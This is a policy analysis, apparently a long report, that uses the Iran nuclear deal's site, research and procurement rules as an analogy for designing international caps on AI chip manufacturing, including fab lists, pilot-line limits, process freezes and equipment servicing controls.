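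Uranium enrichment and medical isotope production could not share a room. World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* reports that TVEL suspended its work in December because traces of uranium gas would make the isotopes unfit for medical use. TVEL would return only if Iran dismantled the enriching cascades and cleaned the premises. American pressure may also have contributed, since Washington was about to end the waiver that let foreign companies work at Fordow. Iran soon used the machines meant for isotopes to enrich uranium as well.

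Iran could therefore easily resume enrichment at Fordow, but would have struggled to convert the plant to any other use. A finished isotope business might have given Iran a reason not to resume enrichment, but four cascades would still have been installed beside it. Iran later installed better centrifuges there. The conflict research organization Crisis Group quotes an IAEA report that a cascade of 166 IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow had begun enriching uranium to 20%.

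### The plant nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged a visit for the next day but canceled it when Israel's bombing campaign began. They asked again in February 2026 and offered to start by examining the plant's design at an office in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

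Inspectors had still not seen the plant in November 2026, when Reuters reported that the IAEA did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* concludes that Iran meant to put it there.

Under the deal's site rule, installing centrifuges at Isfahan would have been a violation whatever the plant's size or purpose. But the rule does not help inspectors find a plant, and Iran had declared this one too late for them to see it. The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 requires a country to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The original version normally required it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the modified version in February 2021,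 according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

An agreement on fabs should copy the stricter version and require the exact location of each building. Since a fab takes years to build, inspectors would then have plenty of time to visit before the first lithography tool arrived.

### A list of AI chip plants

Neither proposed production cap would confine AI chipmaking to a fixed list of plants. The MIRI draft comes closest, but it would allow any plant that could be monitored. A list modeled on the Natanz rule would have to cover memory and packaging plants as well as those that make processors. If it included everyone who now makes AI chips in quantity, it would look roughly like this.

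| Stage | Likely entries |
|---|---|
| Processors | TSMC's plants in Tainan, Taiwan, and in Arizona; its newer 2-nanometer plants in Taiwan; Samsung's advanced fabs; SMIC's 7-nanometer fabs in China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea; Micron plants in Japan and Taiwan; CXMT and YMTC plants in China as they begin production |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's plants in Taiwan; SPIL, Amkor and Intel plants that take orders TSMC cannot fill |

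Production under a tight cap would need far fewer plants. Making 333,000 H100-equivalents a month, the limit used earlier, takes about 7,000 wafers on a 3-nanometer process, while a large fab can process tens of thousands. One fab could therefore make all the permitted processors, much as Natanz did all of Iran's permitted enrichment.

Fabs left off the list would be harder to police than unlisted sites were in Iran. The Iran deal could ban centrifuges outside the named sites because Iran had no other use for them. Unlisted fabs would still need their lithography tools to make phone and computer chips, so the rule could ban them from making AI chips but not from having the tools. Inspectors would have to keep visiting these fabs to check what they were making, so a site rule would reduce the number of inspectors needed by less than it did in Iran.

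High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are more like enrichment, because AI chips use nearly all the supply. An agreement could therefore ban equipment for stacking high-bandwidth memory everywhere except at named plants. Inspectors who found such a machine elsewhere could report a violation without knowing what it had made. The few other users of this memory and packaging would have to buy from the named plants.

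### Converting the other fabs

A fab that makes both AI and phone processors on the same node could stop making AI chips without changing any machines. Each chip design needs its own set of photomasks, the patterned plates through which (or off which, in EUV) a lithography tool projects light onto the wafer, so the fab would only have to stop using the AI chips' masks.

This kind of conversion would be almost as easy to reverse as Fordow's. If the masks stayed in the building, the fab could start making AI wafers the same day. Inspectors should remove the masks or watch their destruction, and mask makers should have to report new orders. A government with the design files could still order another set, so losing the masks would probably delay a return to AI chips by weeks rather than years. Moving the fab to much older products and removing its best tools would be harder to reverse, but would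 also end its production of modern phone chips.

Inspectors would also need a way to recognize AI chips. Die size is a useful clue, because a wafer holds many more phone processors than large AI dies, and an inspector can see the difference once the wafer is finished. But some graphics and server chips are also large, and a designer could split an accelerator into many small dies and join them during packaging.

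American export rules handle the same doubt by putting the burden of proof on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that when chipmakers and packagers export logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, the rules presume the chips are for data centers, a presumption that can be overcome in three ways. A similar rule for unlisted fabs could count each large design as an AI chip until its owner showed otherwise. Makers of ordinary chips would have much more paperwork, but inspectors would not have to work out the purpose of every wafer themselves.

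### Where a fab ends

Confining capped production to named fabs works only if the boundaries between fabs are drawn well. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two fabs owned by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. The bridge made them, for production purposes, one continuous cleanroom. One fab made advanced processors for AI and was on the US Entity List, which restricts sales to named foreign organizations. The other officially ran older processes and could import equipment that the first could not.

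Patel and colleagues show that SMIC could have shared tools this way, but they do not document which wafers crossed the bridge. The opportunity alone matters to someone drafting a rule, because if an agreement treated the buildings as separate sites, a wafer could start in the listed fab, cross the bridge for a few steps on uncounted tools, and return.

Under a US rule change in December 2024, when a buyer's building is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, the seller must treat the two as a single facility unless the government issues an opinion clearing the sale, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The rule doesn't address wafers trucked between separate buildings. Patel and colleagues also describe an unrestricted startup, Pengjin, that was building a cleanroom across the street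 from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced chips. Fabs carry wafers in sealed boxes, so moving them across a street would not be hard.

The boundary of a named fab should therefore include every building with a connected cleanroom and every other place where its wafers go for processing. Inspectors would count all unfinished wafers that cross the boundary. Contamination might have helped inspectors at Fordow, but it wouldn't help them at a fab, because AI and phone wafers can share a cleanroom without leaving a trace on each other.

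This boundary can become very large because chipmakers often build several connected fabs on one campus. Naming the part that makes AI chips could therefore bring a lot of phone chip production under daily inspection. A company could avoid this by moving its AI production to a separate building, which would also make the inspectors' work easier.

Patel and colleagues conclude that controlling Chinese fabs one by one does not work, because companies can set up new ones faster than regulators can list them. This is a strong objection to a list of forbidden fabs but a weaker one to a list of permitted fabs, since a new company would not be on it and would have no right to make AI chips. They also warn that companies can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. A list of permitted fabs would not prevent this, so inspectors would have to track the tools as well as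 the buildings.

### The price of concentration

Factories at known locations are easy to attack. Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, writes that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating in Iran. A public list of fabs would tell an attacker little, because the locations of the large ones are already well known. But concentrating production in the listed fabs would make each one a more valuable target, and would give a government that feared attack a reason to build a hidden one.

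Earthquakes are a smaller problem for the agreement than for the companies. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and its fabs usually recover quickly. If one stopped the only named fab for six months, the world's stock of AI chips would shrink by about 8 to 17%, assuming chips last three to six years and wear out at an even rate. Most data centers would keep running. The more serious risk is that governments would demand an emergency replacement and then keep it running after the first fab reopened. An agreement should name a reserve site in advance and set a date for it to stop production.

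A blockade is more dangerous because another government can choose its timing. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and China claims the island. If every permitted processor came from Tainan, Beijing could threaten the world's supply of new AI chips. Chipmakers are reducing that risk by building in Arizona and elsewhere, which a Taiwan-only list would forbid. Leaving Taiwan off the list would be no easier, because many people there believe the world's need for their chips helps protect them from invasion, and they would have to give that up under an agreement led by Washington and Beijing.

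Inspection in Taiwan is at least possible. The IAEA has inspected nuclear facilities there for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member. Choosing which fabs to name would be harder than inspecting them. China is unlikely to accept a list with no Chinese fab, and the United States is unlikely to rely on Taiwan alone when it has advanced fabs in Arizona.

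The likely compromise is one named processor fab in each of the three host countries. But a fab that can process 30,000 wafers a month could make processors for more than a million H100-equivalents a month, close to world output in late 2025. Each host would therefore have a breakout plant unless the agreement kept another stage of production out of its reach. High-bandwidth memory is the best candidate, since a packaging line can be rebuilt faster than a memory plant. If all the named memory plants were in South Korea, a government that seized its own processor fab would still have to find memory. But South Korea could then stop production for everyone, even governments that had kept to the agreement.

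## Can development of the next manufacturing process be limited?

Limiting AI chipmaking to named fabs would not stop those fabs from developing processes that put more computing power on each wafer. The Iran deal had a similar problem with better centrifuges. It allowed research on them but limited which models Iran could test, how many it could run together and whether it could keep the enriched uranium they produced.

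### What Iran could test

Under paragraph 32 of the deal's annex, as published by the EEAS, Iran could build or test, with or without uranium, only the centrifuge models named in the deal. The limits on each advanced model ran for ten years.

| Model | Tests without uranium | Tests with uranium |
|---|---|---|
| IR-2m, IR-6s, IR-7 | Up to two single machines of each | None |
| IR-4 | Up to two single machines | One machine, and a cascade of up to 10 |
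| IR-5 | Up to two single machines | One machine |
| IR-6, IR-8 | Up to two single machines of each | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades; up to 30 machines of each from July 2024 |

Iran would have been allowed the largest test cascades from July 2024, eight and a half years into the deal, so it would have had only 18 months with them before the limits ended. Iran had to run all tests with uranium at the pilot plant at Natanz and remove pipework there so that the test lines suited small groups of machines rather than full cascades.

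A cascade normally sends enriched uranium to one container and depleted uranium to another. In the IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades, Iran had to weld the outlet pipes so that the two streams recombined before leaving, which restored the composition of the original gas. Engineers could measure how well the machines separated the isotopes but could not collect any enriched uranium.

The deal let Iran keep modeling new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. To build a prototype, Iran had to present the full project to the Joint Commission and get its approval. Requiring approval at the prototype stage was practical because inspectors can find a spinning rotor but not a simulation. To keep Iran from getting around the centrifuge limits, Paragraph 81 also barred it from switching to lasers or any other enrichment method for ten years.

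These rules came too late to stop Iran from inventing better centrifuges. It had already designed the IR-6 and had run 164-machine cascades of the IR-2m and the IR-4. But it lacked experience building such machines by the thousand and running them together, and the limits on their number kept it from gaining that experience.

### What Iran learned after it dropped the limits

Iran gave almost no warning before altering its centrifuge test lines. On 5 September 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would drop its research commitments. Three days later, Iran said it would collect enriched and depleted uranium separately in four test lines, and inspectors found that it had already changed the pipes in two of them, according to the IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019). According to a second IAEA report, dated 26 September, every cascade in those two lines was collecting enriched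 uranium or ready to do so.

Iran then began using advanced centrifuges on a large scale. In May 2025 the IAEA counted 39 IR-2m, 23 IR-4 and three IR-6 cascades in the main plant at Natanz, and ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow, though not all were enriching uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) put the number of advanced centrifuges at nearly 13,355. Iran was also testing two models that the deal did not list, the IR-8B and IR-9.

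The pilot plant had also become a production site. Two of the lines that Iran called "R&D production lines" made 19.2 kg of UF6 enriched up to 60% between February and May 2025.

Kelsey Davenport argues in the Arms Control Association's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA* that Iran could reverse some breaches by giving up its extra uranium and stopping enrichment at Fordow, but could not unlearn how to make and run efficient centrifuges, enrich to 60% or arrange cascades to switch quickly between enrichment levels. She wrote in 2024 that, for the same reason, military strikes would set the program back only temporarily. The June 2025 attacks hit the pilot plant and other sites, but the engineers' knowledge did not depend on the building.

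Matthew Sharp's post in Strategic Simplicity estimates how much that knowledge would shorten a breakout. Sharp supposes that Iran returns to the old limits of about 5,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of uranium, then breaks out by installing six cascades a month, its 2025 rate, with machines that each deliver about 6 SWU a year. Iran would have enough 3.67% uranium in just over three months instead of seven, and enough for a bomb in four to five. Even if it started with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months.

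His totals include time to set up cascades for the last step. The simplified version of his model, which gave 8.3 months for the original deal, leaves out this setup time but shows how much each change matters.

| New cascades | Starting point | Months to a bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Two a month, IR-1 | Old limits | 8.3 |
| Six a month, IR-1 | Old limits | 6.6 |
| Two a month, 6 SWU per machine | Old limits | 5.4 |
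| Six a month, 6 SWU per machine | Old limits | 3.8 |
| Six a month, 6 SWU per machine | No machines, no uranium | 5.2 |

Better machines alone save Iran 2.9 months, while faster installation alone saves 1.7 months. The research limits therefore protected a large part of the original warning time. A new limit on the number of centrifuges cannot fully replace them, because even a limit of zero would not restore all of that time.

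Sharp's estimate assumes that Iran has the centrifuges ready to install. Iran may have been using up a stockpile of them in 2025, and attacks have since damaged its factories. But the IAEA says it can never restore its record of how many centrifuges and parts Iran made after February 2021, so other governments can't be sure that Iran is short of them.

### The same rules for a pilot line

Chipmakers develop a new process on a pilot line, a small production line where they test each step on real wafers. The rules below are based on an analogy with the Iran deal that neither proposal for a fab cap makes.

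| Iran deal | Chip equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed centrifuge models | Only listed processes, defined by measurements | Small changes can add up to a new process |
| Up to 30 IR-6s in a test cascade | About 250 test wafers a month | One EUV tool can print ten times as many |
| Enriched and depleted streams mixed again | No complete AI chips on test wafers; destruction after measurement | Inspectors must account for every wafer |
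| All uranium tests at one pilot plant | Named pilot lines | Companies may sell chips made on development tools |
| Approval before a prototype | Approval before the first wafer | Simulation may replace some testing |
| Gas centrifuges only | Listed lithography methods only | The ban might also block cheaper ways to make ordinary memory |

The figure of 250 wafers a month is based on the largest permitted IR-6 test, which used 30 centrifuges. At 6 SWU each, they have 3.6% of the capacity of the 5,000 SWU plant at Natanz. The same share of the 3-nanometer ceiling worked out earlier, 7,000 wafers a month, is about 250. This is only a starting point, since Iran could also have tested 30 IR-8s.

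A limit on pilot-line tools would not be enough to enforce this. A pilot line needs at least one of each kind of tool, and one EUV tool can make enough exposures for about 2,500 3-nanometer wafers a month, so inspectors would have to count wafers. A tool limit would still help against a breakout by keeping a pilot line from turning into a large fab.

Even 250 test wafers a month could matter if the company kept the chips. At the earlier estimate of 48 H100-equivalents per wafer for a 3-nanometer process, ten months of test wafers would hold 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day training run at the highest of the proposed limits.

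Crushing finished test wafers would prevent their chips from being used, but someone could swap or hide the wafers first. A safer rule would keep complete accelerators off test wafers. Engineers could still learn a great deal from patterns made only for measurement, or from wafers that go through only some of the steps. Inspectors could check the photomasks before the company used them, and the resulting wafers would be nearly as useless as Iran's remixed uranium.

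The rule would also slow learning, its main purpose. A few wafers can show that a new transistor works, but engineers need far more to learn how to make billions reliably, because rare defects appear only in large samples. Having only a handful of IR-6 centrifuges similarly limited what Iran's engineers could learn about running them reliably in large numbers.

Little would be lost if governments soon adopted an equivalent of paragraph 81. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* identifies one credible alternative to projecting patterns with light, a Canon machine that presses them into the wafer. It handles 80 to 100 wafers an hour and prints lines no finer than 14 nanometers. No major contract chipmaker has committed to mass-producing processors with it.

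### What a freeze would catch

High NA tools seem the obvious thing to restrict. They can print features 1.7 times smaller than ordinary EUV tools and cost about $400 million each, according to LaPedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. ASML recorded revenue from only two in 2025, so they would be easy to count.

But a ban on High NA would affect PC processors rather than most AI processors. Intel already uses these tools for some layers of a PC processor made with its 18A process. TSMC, which makes most AI processors, plans to develop its next processes, A16 and A14, without them, by exposing some layers more than once on ordinary EUV tools.

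A freeze that banned any process not yet in volume production would do better. It would stop TSMC's A14, whichever tools TSMC used, as well as Samsung's 1.4-nanometer process and Intel's 14A, which Tom's Hardware reports is due to enter early production in 2027. Intel's 18A could continue, because a ban could not undo what Intel has already learned from making it.

Labeling a tool "research only" is also a weak limit, because a development site can support production. Intel qualified the High NA layers of its PC processor at its development site in Oregon, and Iran's pilot plant went from testing centrifuges to producing enriched uranium. A rule should therefore limit what leaves the site, whether the company calls the line research or production.

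Later steps would be easier to stop because nobody has built the equipment yet. In September 2026, for example, ASML and TSMC announced a plan to replace today's 6-inch photomasks with 12-inch ones (ASML 2026). A High NA tool prints a smaller area in one exposure than an ordinary EUV tool, so a large chip may need two exposures stitched together. Bigger masks would avoid the stitching and make the tools faster.

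The companies aim to have a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033. LaPedus reported in July that TSMC was unwilling to pay for High NA in the near term, but TSMC now intends to use it in volume from 2030. An agreement reached before 2031 could stop the larger masks at the pilot stage. Switching to them also requires new equipment from several suppliers, so it would be very hard to do in secret.

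A freeze on new processes would add little to a wafer cap lasting two or three years, but it would matter a good deal over a decade. TSMC has said that its A14 process will fit about 20% more logic into the same area than its 2-nanometer process. If a wafer cap gives a year's warning and computing power rises in line with density, moving to A14 would cut the warning to ten months, and it would take four such steps to cut it to less than six. Iran's move from the IR-1 to a 6 SWU machine was a much bigger jump.

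### How to define a process

Negotiators could borrow some of the legal wording from US export controls, which restrict trade rather than research but still have to define "advanced." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) traces these controls to an October 2022 rule aimed at China's military modernization.

As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* classifies a logic chip as "advanced-node" if its process is 16/14 nanometers or less, or if its transistors are non-planar, meaning they do not lie flat on the silicon. The node refers to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, so a chipmaker cannot avoid the rule by renaming its process.

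The rule defines advanced DRAM by physical measurements. A chip counts as advanced if each memory cell covers less than 0.0026 square micrometers, if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or if a die has more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon. The bureau changed this definition in December 2024. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the change took account of 3D stacking and other newer designs. An agreement on fabs would need a similar way to update its definitions.

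The 16/14-nanometer line is too old for a freeze, since chipmakers passed it years ago. The freeze would have to be defined by the best process now in volume production, with limits on transistor density and wire spacing. The agreement could also list permitted types of transistor. These would include gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel, because Intel already sells chips that use them. Work on old processes could stay unrestricted. It would be reasonable to exempt logic chips of the 28-nanometer generation or older, which another US regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations treats as "legacy".

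Defining research is harder. Part 772 of the US export regulations uses "development" for every stage before serial production, from design research to prototypes and pilot production. This is broader than the Iran deal, which did not restrict early design work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also restricted exports of software specially designed for developing gate-all-around chips. A freeze on developing the next process would be easier to check if it exempted early design work, as the Iran deal did, and began with the first wafer.

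A September 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security comes closest to a control on process research. It covers the technology for making gate-all-around transistors at a "wafer production facility", including "process recipes" (the settings for each manufacturing step), but not chip layouts or the software used to draw them. The rule did not define a wafer production facility, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked the government to specify how many wafers a site must produce to count as one.

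A numerical threshold for the size of a pilot line would make the rule clearer for companies. Under a freeze, however, the number should be a ceiling for every pilot line, because a rule that covered only lines above a minimum size would let companies develop the next process on smaller ones.

The 2024 rule also let companies keep sharing the technology, including future versions of it, with foreign staff they already employed, as long as they reported this every year. This exemption makes sense for an export control but would defeat the purpose of a freeze, since every new process is a future version of an old one.

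### Gains that need no new process

Yield can improve for years after a process enters production. Raising it from 70% to 90% gives 29% more working chips from the same wafers, a larger gain than the step to A14. A fab that started at 20%, the low end of estimates for SMIC's 5-nanometer process, could triple its output by reaching 60%.

Governments could hardly ban yield improvements, because finding and fixing defects is part of running a fab. There is a precedent for limiting improvements to machines. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML may not raise the throughput of tools already in China by more than 1%. But a fab's own engineers can raise yields without ASML's help. It would be better to measure yields regularly and permit fewer wafers as yields rise. Yield also can't exceed 100%, so a fab at 70% can get at most 43% more working chips from each wafer.

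A freeze on manufacturing processes would not stop chip designs from improving. Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell chips with versions of the same TSMC process. By Nvidia's published figures, each Blackwell die performs about 14% more 8-bit operations a second than a Hopper die. For work that needs only 4-bit precision, which Hopper does not support directly, it is about 2.3 times as fast. A count in H100-equivalents would have missed most of this improvement.

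Better packaging can also get more computing power from each wafer. Small dies are less likely than large ones to contain a defect, and a packager can join several good ones into a single accelerator. A useful rule in Part 772 adds up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in a package. A limit on finished computing power would count most of these gains while a country was complying. After a breach, though, the violator could put its best design on every wafer, so estimates of breakout time should assume it would.

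AI-assisted research is the hardest case, because it could let simulation replace some tests on physical wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's subsidiary Brion already helps existing EUV tools print finer features by adjusting mask patterns to correct for optical distortion. If AI could also predict which process recipes would work, developers would have fewer to try on wafers. If it halved the number needed, developers could learn as much from 250 test wafers as they now do from 500, and the limit would have to fall to have the same effect.

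Testing would still take time. If a wafer needs three months to go through a fab, four full rounds of trials take a year, however quickly AI plans each one. AI would shorten development most by reducing the number of rounds, and a company could do that work before asking for permission to make any wafers.

Governments could go further than the Iran deal and restrict the simulations. The MIRI draft would already place every cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring, so inspectors would know where most large simulations could run. But they would struggle to tell which simulations to stop, because chipmakers need much of the same software to prepare masks for permitted chips.

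## Who would approve new equipment, spare parts and servicing?

A fab under a cap would still need regular deliveries, some of which could raise its output. The Iran deal addressed a similar problem with nuclear imports by setting up a procurement channel through which other governments could block sensitive goods before they reached Iran.

### How the channel worked

The rules are in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which reprints the whole deal, including Annex IV on the Joint Commission. They covered goods on two international lists, one of goods made for nuclear use and one of "dual-use" goods that ordinary industry also buys. Exporting governments also had to seek approval for anything else they thought could help Iran break the deal. Related training, finance and technical help needed approval too, as did Iranian investment in uranium mines abroad.

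The exporter's government applied, rather than Iran or the company selling the goods.

1. The government sent the Security Council a proposal naming the goods, the seller, the buyer, and the place and purpose of use. An Iranian authority had to certify the purpose.
2. The Council passed the proposal to the Procurement Working Group, in which Iran and the six powers each had a vote. An EU official coordinated the group without voting.
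3. Members had 20 working days to approve or reject the proposal, and any of them could ask for 10 more. Silence counted as consent, but one objection was enough to block a sale.
4. Any two members could refer a blocked proposal to the Joint Commission, which had 10 working days to approve it by consensus. A determined objector could therefore still stop it.
5. The Security Council had five working days to reject a recommendation. If it did nothing, the recommendation stood.

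The slowest route took about 50 working days. The last step was close to a formality, because rejecting a recommendation required a Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

After delivery, Iran had to let the IAEA visit the places where it used goods from the nuclear list. The exporting government checked how Iran used dual-use goods, and could ask the Joint Commission for experts.

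Three projects the powers wanted did not need case-by-case approval: converting two cascades at Fordow, exporting surplus uranium and rebuilding the Arak reactor. Governments only had to give ten days' notice before taking part.

### Few requests, one refusal

The Joint Commission reported on the channel every six months. The table gives the counts from reports that the Security Council published in December 2016, June 2017, June 2018 and December 2018.

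| Half-year ending | Proposals reviewed | Governments applying | Recommended for approval | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| June 2017 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| June 2018 | 13 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| December 2018 | 5 new, 3 carried over | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In these four six-month periods, the group backed 20 proposals and refused one, and governments withdrew five. A withdrawal may have been a polite way to avoid a refusal, so the approval rate probably overstates how lenient the group was.

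Unfamiliarity may explain some of the low use, since the group kept having to explain the process to governments. But people were curious about the rules, and the Council's web page on the resolution had at least 70,000 views in its first months (UN Security Council, 2016). Iran also built its own centrifuges, and the deal permitted little work that needed imports. The American withdrawal in May 2018 then made trade with Iran riskier for any company that also did business in the United States. Over the next six months, the number of governments applying fell from three to one.

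Activity in the procurement channel seems to have stayed low. The Council's representatives for the resolution circulated 81 notes in the first half of 2018 and 14 in the second half of 2023. These notes covered all business under the resolution, so they are only a rough guide to procurement. The channel ended in September 2025, about three weeks before it was due to expire, because restoring UN sanctions automatically canceled the paragraphs that had created it.

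### Chips and the tools that make them

The MIRI draft presumes approval for sales of chips between member countries, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while equipment can keep producing chips for many years, even after its owner has left the agreement. Countries outside the agreement could buy neither chips nor equipment.

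By the earlier estimate, one EUV tool can support production of about 785,000 H100-equivalents a year, so approving its sale is like approving a shipment of that size every year until the tool wears out.

### Sorting a fab's requests

The draft has no detailed rules for parts and servicing, so the scheme below is drawn by analogy with the Iran deal. Only deliveries that add capacity would go through slow, case-by-case review.

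| Request | Approval | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Case by case, by consensus | Counts toward the ceiling from delivery |
| Upgrade, including software | Once for each type of upgrade | Each installation counts toward the ceiling |
| Major spare part, such as optics or a light source | In advance, for a set number a year | Same performance; the old part goes back to the maker |
| Consumables and minor parts | In bulk, once a year | Quantity matches permitted output; small reserve only |
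| Field service | Standing license for each fab | Named tools and engineers; ends if inspectors report a breach |

A new tool can wait ten weeks for approval, because installing it takes months anyway. Even inexpensive upgrades need careful review, since they can raise output without adding a machine. The panel could study each type of upgrade once and then let the maker install it wherever the ceiling left room.

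Waiting for inspectors to confirm each failure, as the Iran deal required for centrifuges, would be too slow for a fab that runs day and night. An EUV tool that stood idle for ten weeks while a panel considered a replacement part would lose the capacity to make about 150,000 H100-equivalents. A better rule would let the engineer replace the part immediately and keep the broken one for inspectors. Requiring the fab to hand over the old part would also stop it from collecting enough spares to rebuild a tool.

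Consumables, such as the light-sensitive coating on each wafer and the tin in an EUV light source, are not worth separate applications. But a large reserve would help a violator keep making chips after suppliers cut it off, so a month's supply might be a reasonable limit on stocks.

Servicing would overwhelm a panel like Iran's. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion DUV machines need specialized maintenance about every six months. By one estimate China has about 350 of these machines, which alone would need some 350 visits every half-year. The Iran panel never reviewed more than 13 proposals in any half-year in the table. In 2016 one government asked that panel about goods that would stay in Iran only temporarily. Service visits would keep raising the same question, because engineers bring test equipment and take it away again, so a standing license should list that equipment.

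The voting rules would also have to differ. If any member could block a spare part, the United States could shut down a Chinese fab, or China could shut down a Taiwanese one, without proving a violation. Letting one member veto new tools makes sense because delaying them does little harm. For parts and service, approval should continue unless inspectors report a breach or most members object.

### How much leverage does servicing give?

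Refusing Iran an import had little effect on the centrifuges it was already running, because Iran had built them and could repair them. Chipmakers depend much more on their toolmakers for parts, software and engineers who know the machines. An agreement could use that dependence against a country that broke the cap, but experts disagree about how well this would work.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the export controls, thinks withholding servicing would work well. He testified to Congress that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML (McGuire, 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). But ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that someone else would start servicing the machines as soon as ASML left, according to a Chinese-language report (Wang, 2026, *Lithography Giant*). He said this had already happened to other toolmakers, and their customers'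 fabs were still running normally.

ASML has a commercial interest in this answer, but some of McGuire's own evidence supports it. American companies stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs after a US rule barred it. McGuire says those fabs have kept operating and expanded, with the help of tools and servicing from US allies. Chinese engineers have evidently coped without the American makers, though lithography tools may be harder to maintain than the etching and deposition machines that American companies mostly sell.

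Even if McGuire is right, cutting off service might come too late. Suppose a violator seizes 100 EUV tools, and each stops working when its next six-monthly service is due. This assumes EUV tools need service at the same six-month interval as DUV tools. The violator needs only about 23 tools to match the world's late-2025 output of AI chips, and it would still have that many running after four and a half months. In the earlier example, where it needed another 4 million H100-equivalents, it would finish making them in 2.7 months.

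The result changes if memory and packaging limit the violator to 333,000 H100-equivalents a month. It would then need a year to make the chips, but the last tool would stop after six months, with only about half of them made. Control over servicing is therefore useful alongside a cap on memory and packaging but would be a poor substitute for it.

Threatening to end service may also be more useful than ending it. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, argues that ending service would leave China free to take apart machines worth over $25 billion. A Chinese toolmaker could also collect operating data that even the fabs cannot see now, and use it to develop its own machines. ASML would lose its ability to monitor the tools, as Fouquet points out. An agreement should therefore respond to smaller breaches by stopping upgrades,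 and withdraw all service only as a last resort.

### Export controls in late 2026

Governments already approve or refuse many sales of chipmaking equipment. McGuire's testimony sets out how far American and allied rules differed in November 2025.

| Subject | United States | Allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced tools | Barred from all of China | Barred from all of China, apart from some DUV machines |
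| Other tools for advanced Chinese fabs | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Servicing at those fabs | Barred | Mostly allowed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Barred for most of the companies | Mostly allowed |

The differences have moved business from American companies to their competitors. McGuire cites a congressional finding that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from restricted Chinese buyers between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Since 2024 the United States has claimed authority over foreign-made tools that contain any American technology, but it exempts 33 allied countries.

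The MATCH Act would press those allies to adopt the American rules. The bill reached the House in April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it three weeks later, according to AIP's summary of the *MATCH Act of 2026*. The committee text, an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would direct officials to list "chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. It suggests that the equipment list include components such as DUV light sources, optics and lasers. Allies would have 240 days to match the American controls before Washington applied its own controls to their companies. The act would expire after five years.

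Servicing was one of the main points of dispute. The Senate version of the bill would have banned it, while the House version required a license. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act and to require American permission for servicing restricted machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new version gives allies 150 days. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

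How much the change matters depends on how officials treat an ordinary application. The House text called for reviewing service licenses under the same standard as tool sales, a presumption of denial, which is nearly a ban. In the Iranian channel, by contrast, a proposal succeeded if nobody objected.

The Dutch government has called the reach of the proposed US MATCH Act over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Its trade minister told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and might consider countermeasures with the EU if that failed (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at stake. A fab agreement that depended on ASML's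 cooperation would need the Netherlands to help write the rules.

### Smuggled parts and local substitutes

A whole EUV machine is hard to smuggle, but officials still worry that it could happen. *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government* (Zafar, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the US commerce secretary had repeatedly asked ASML whether any had reached China. ASML denied that any had.

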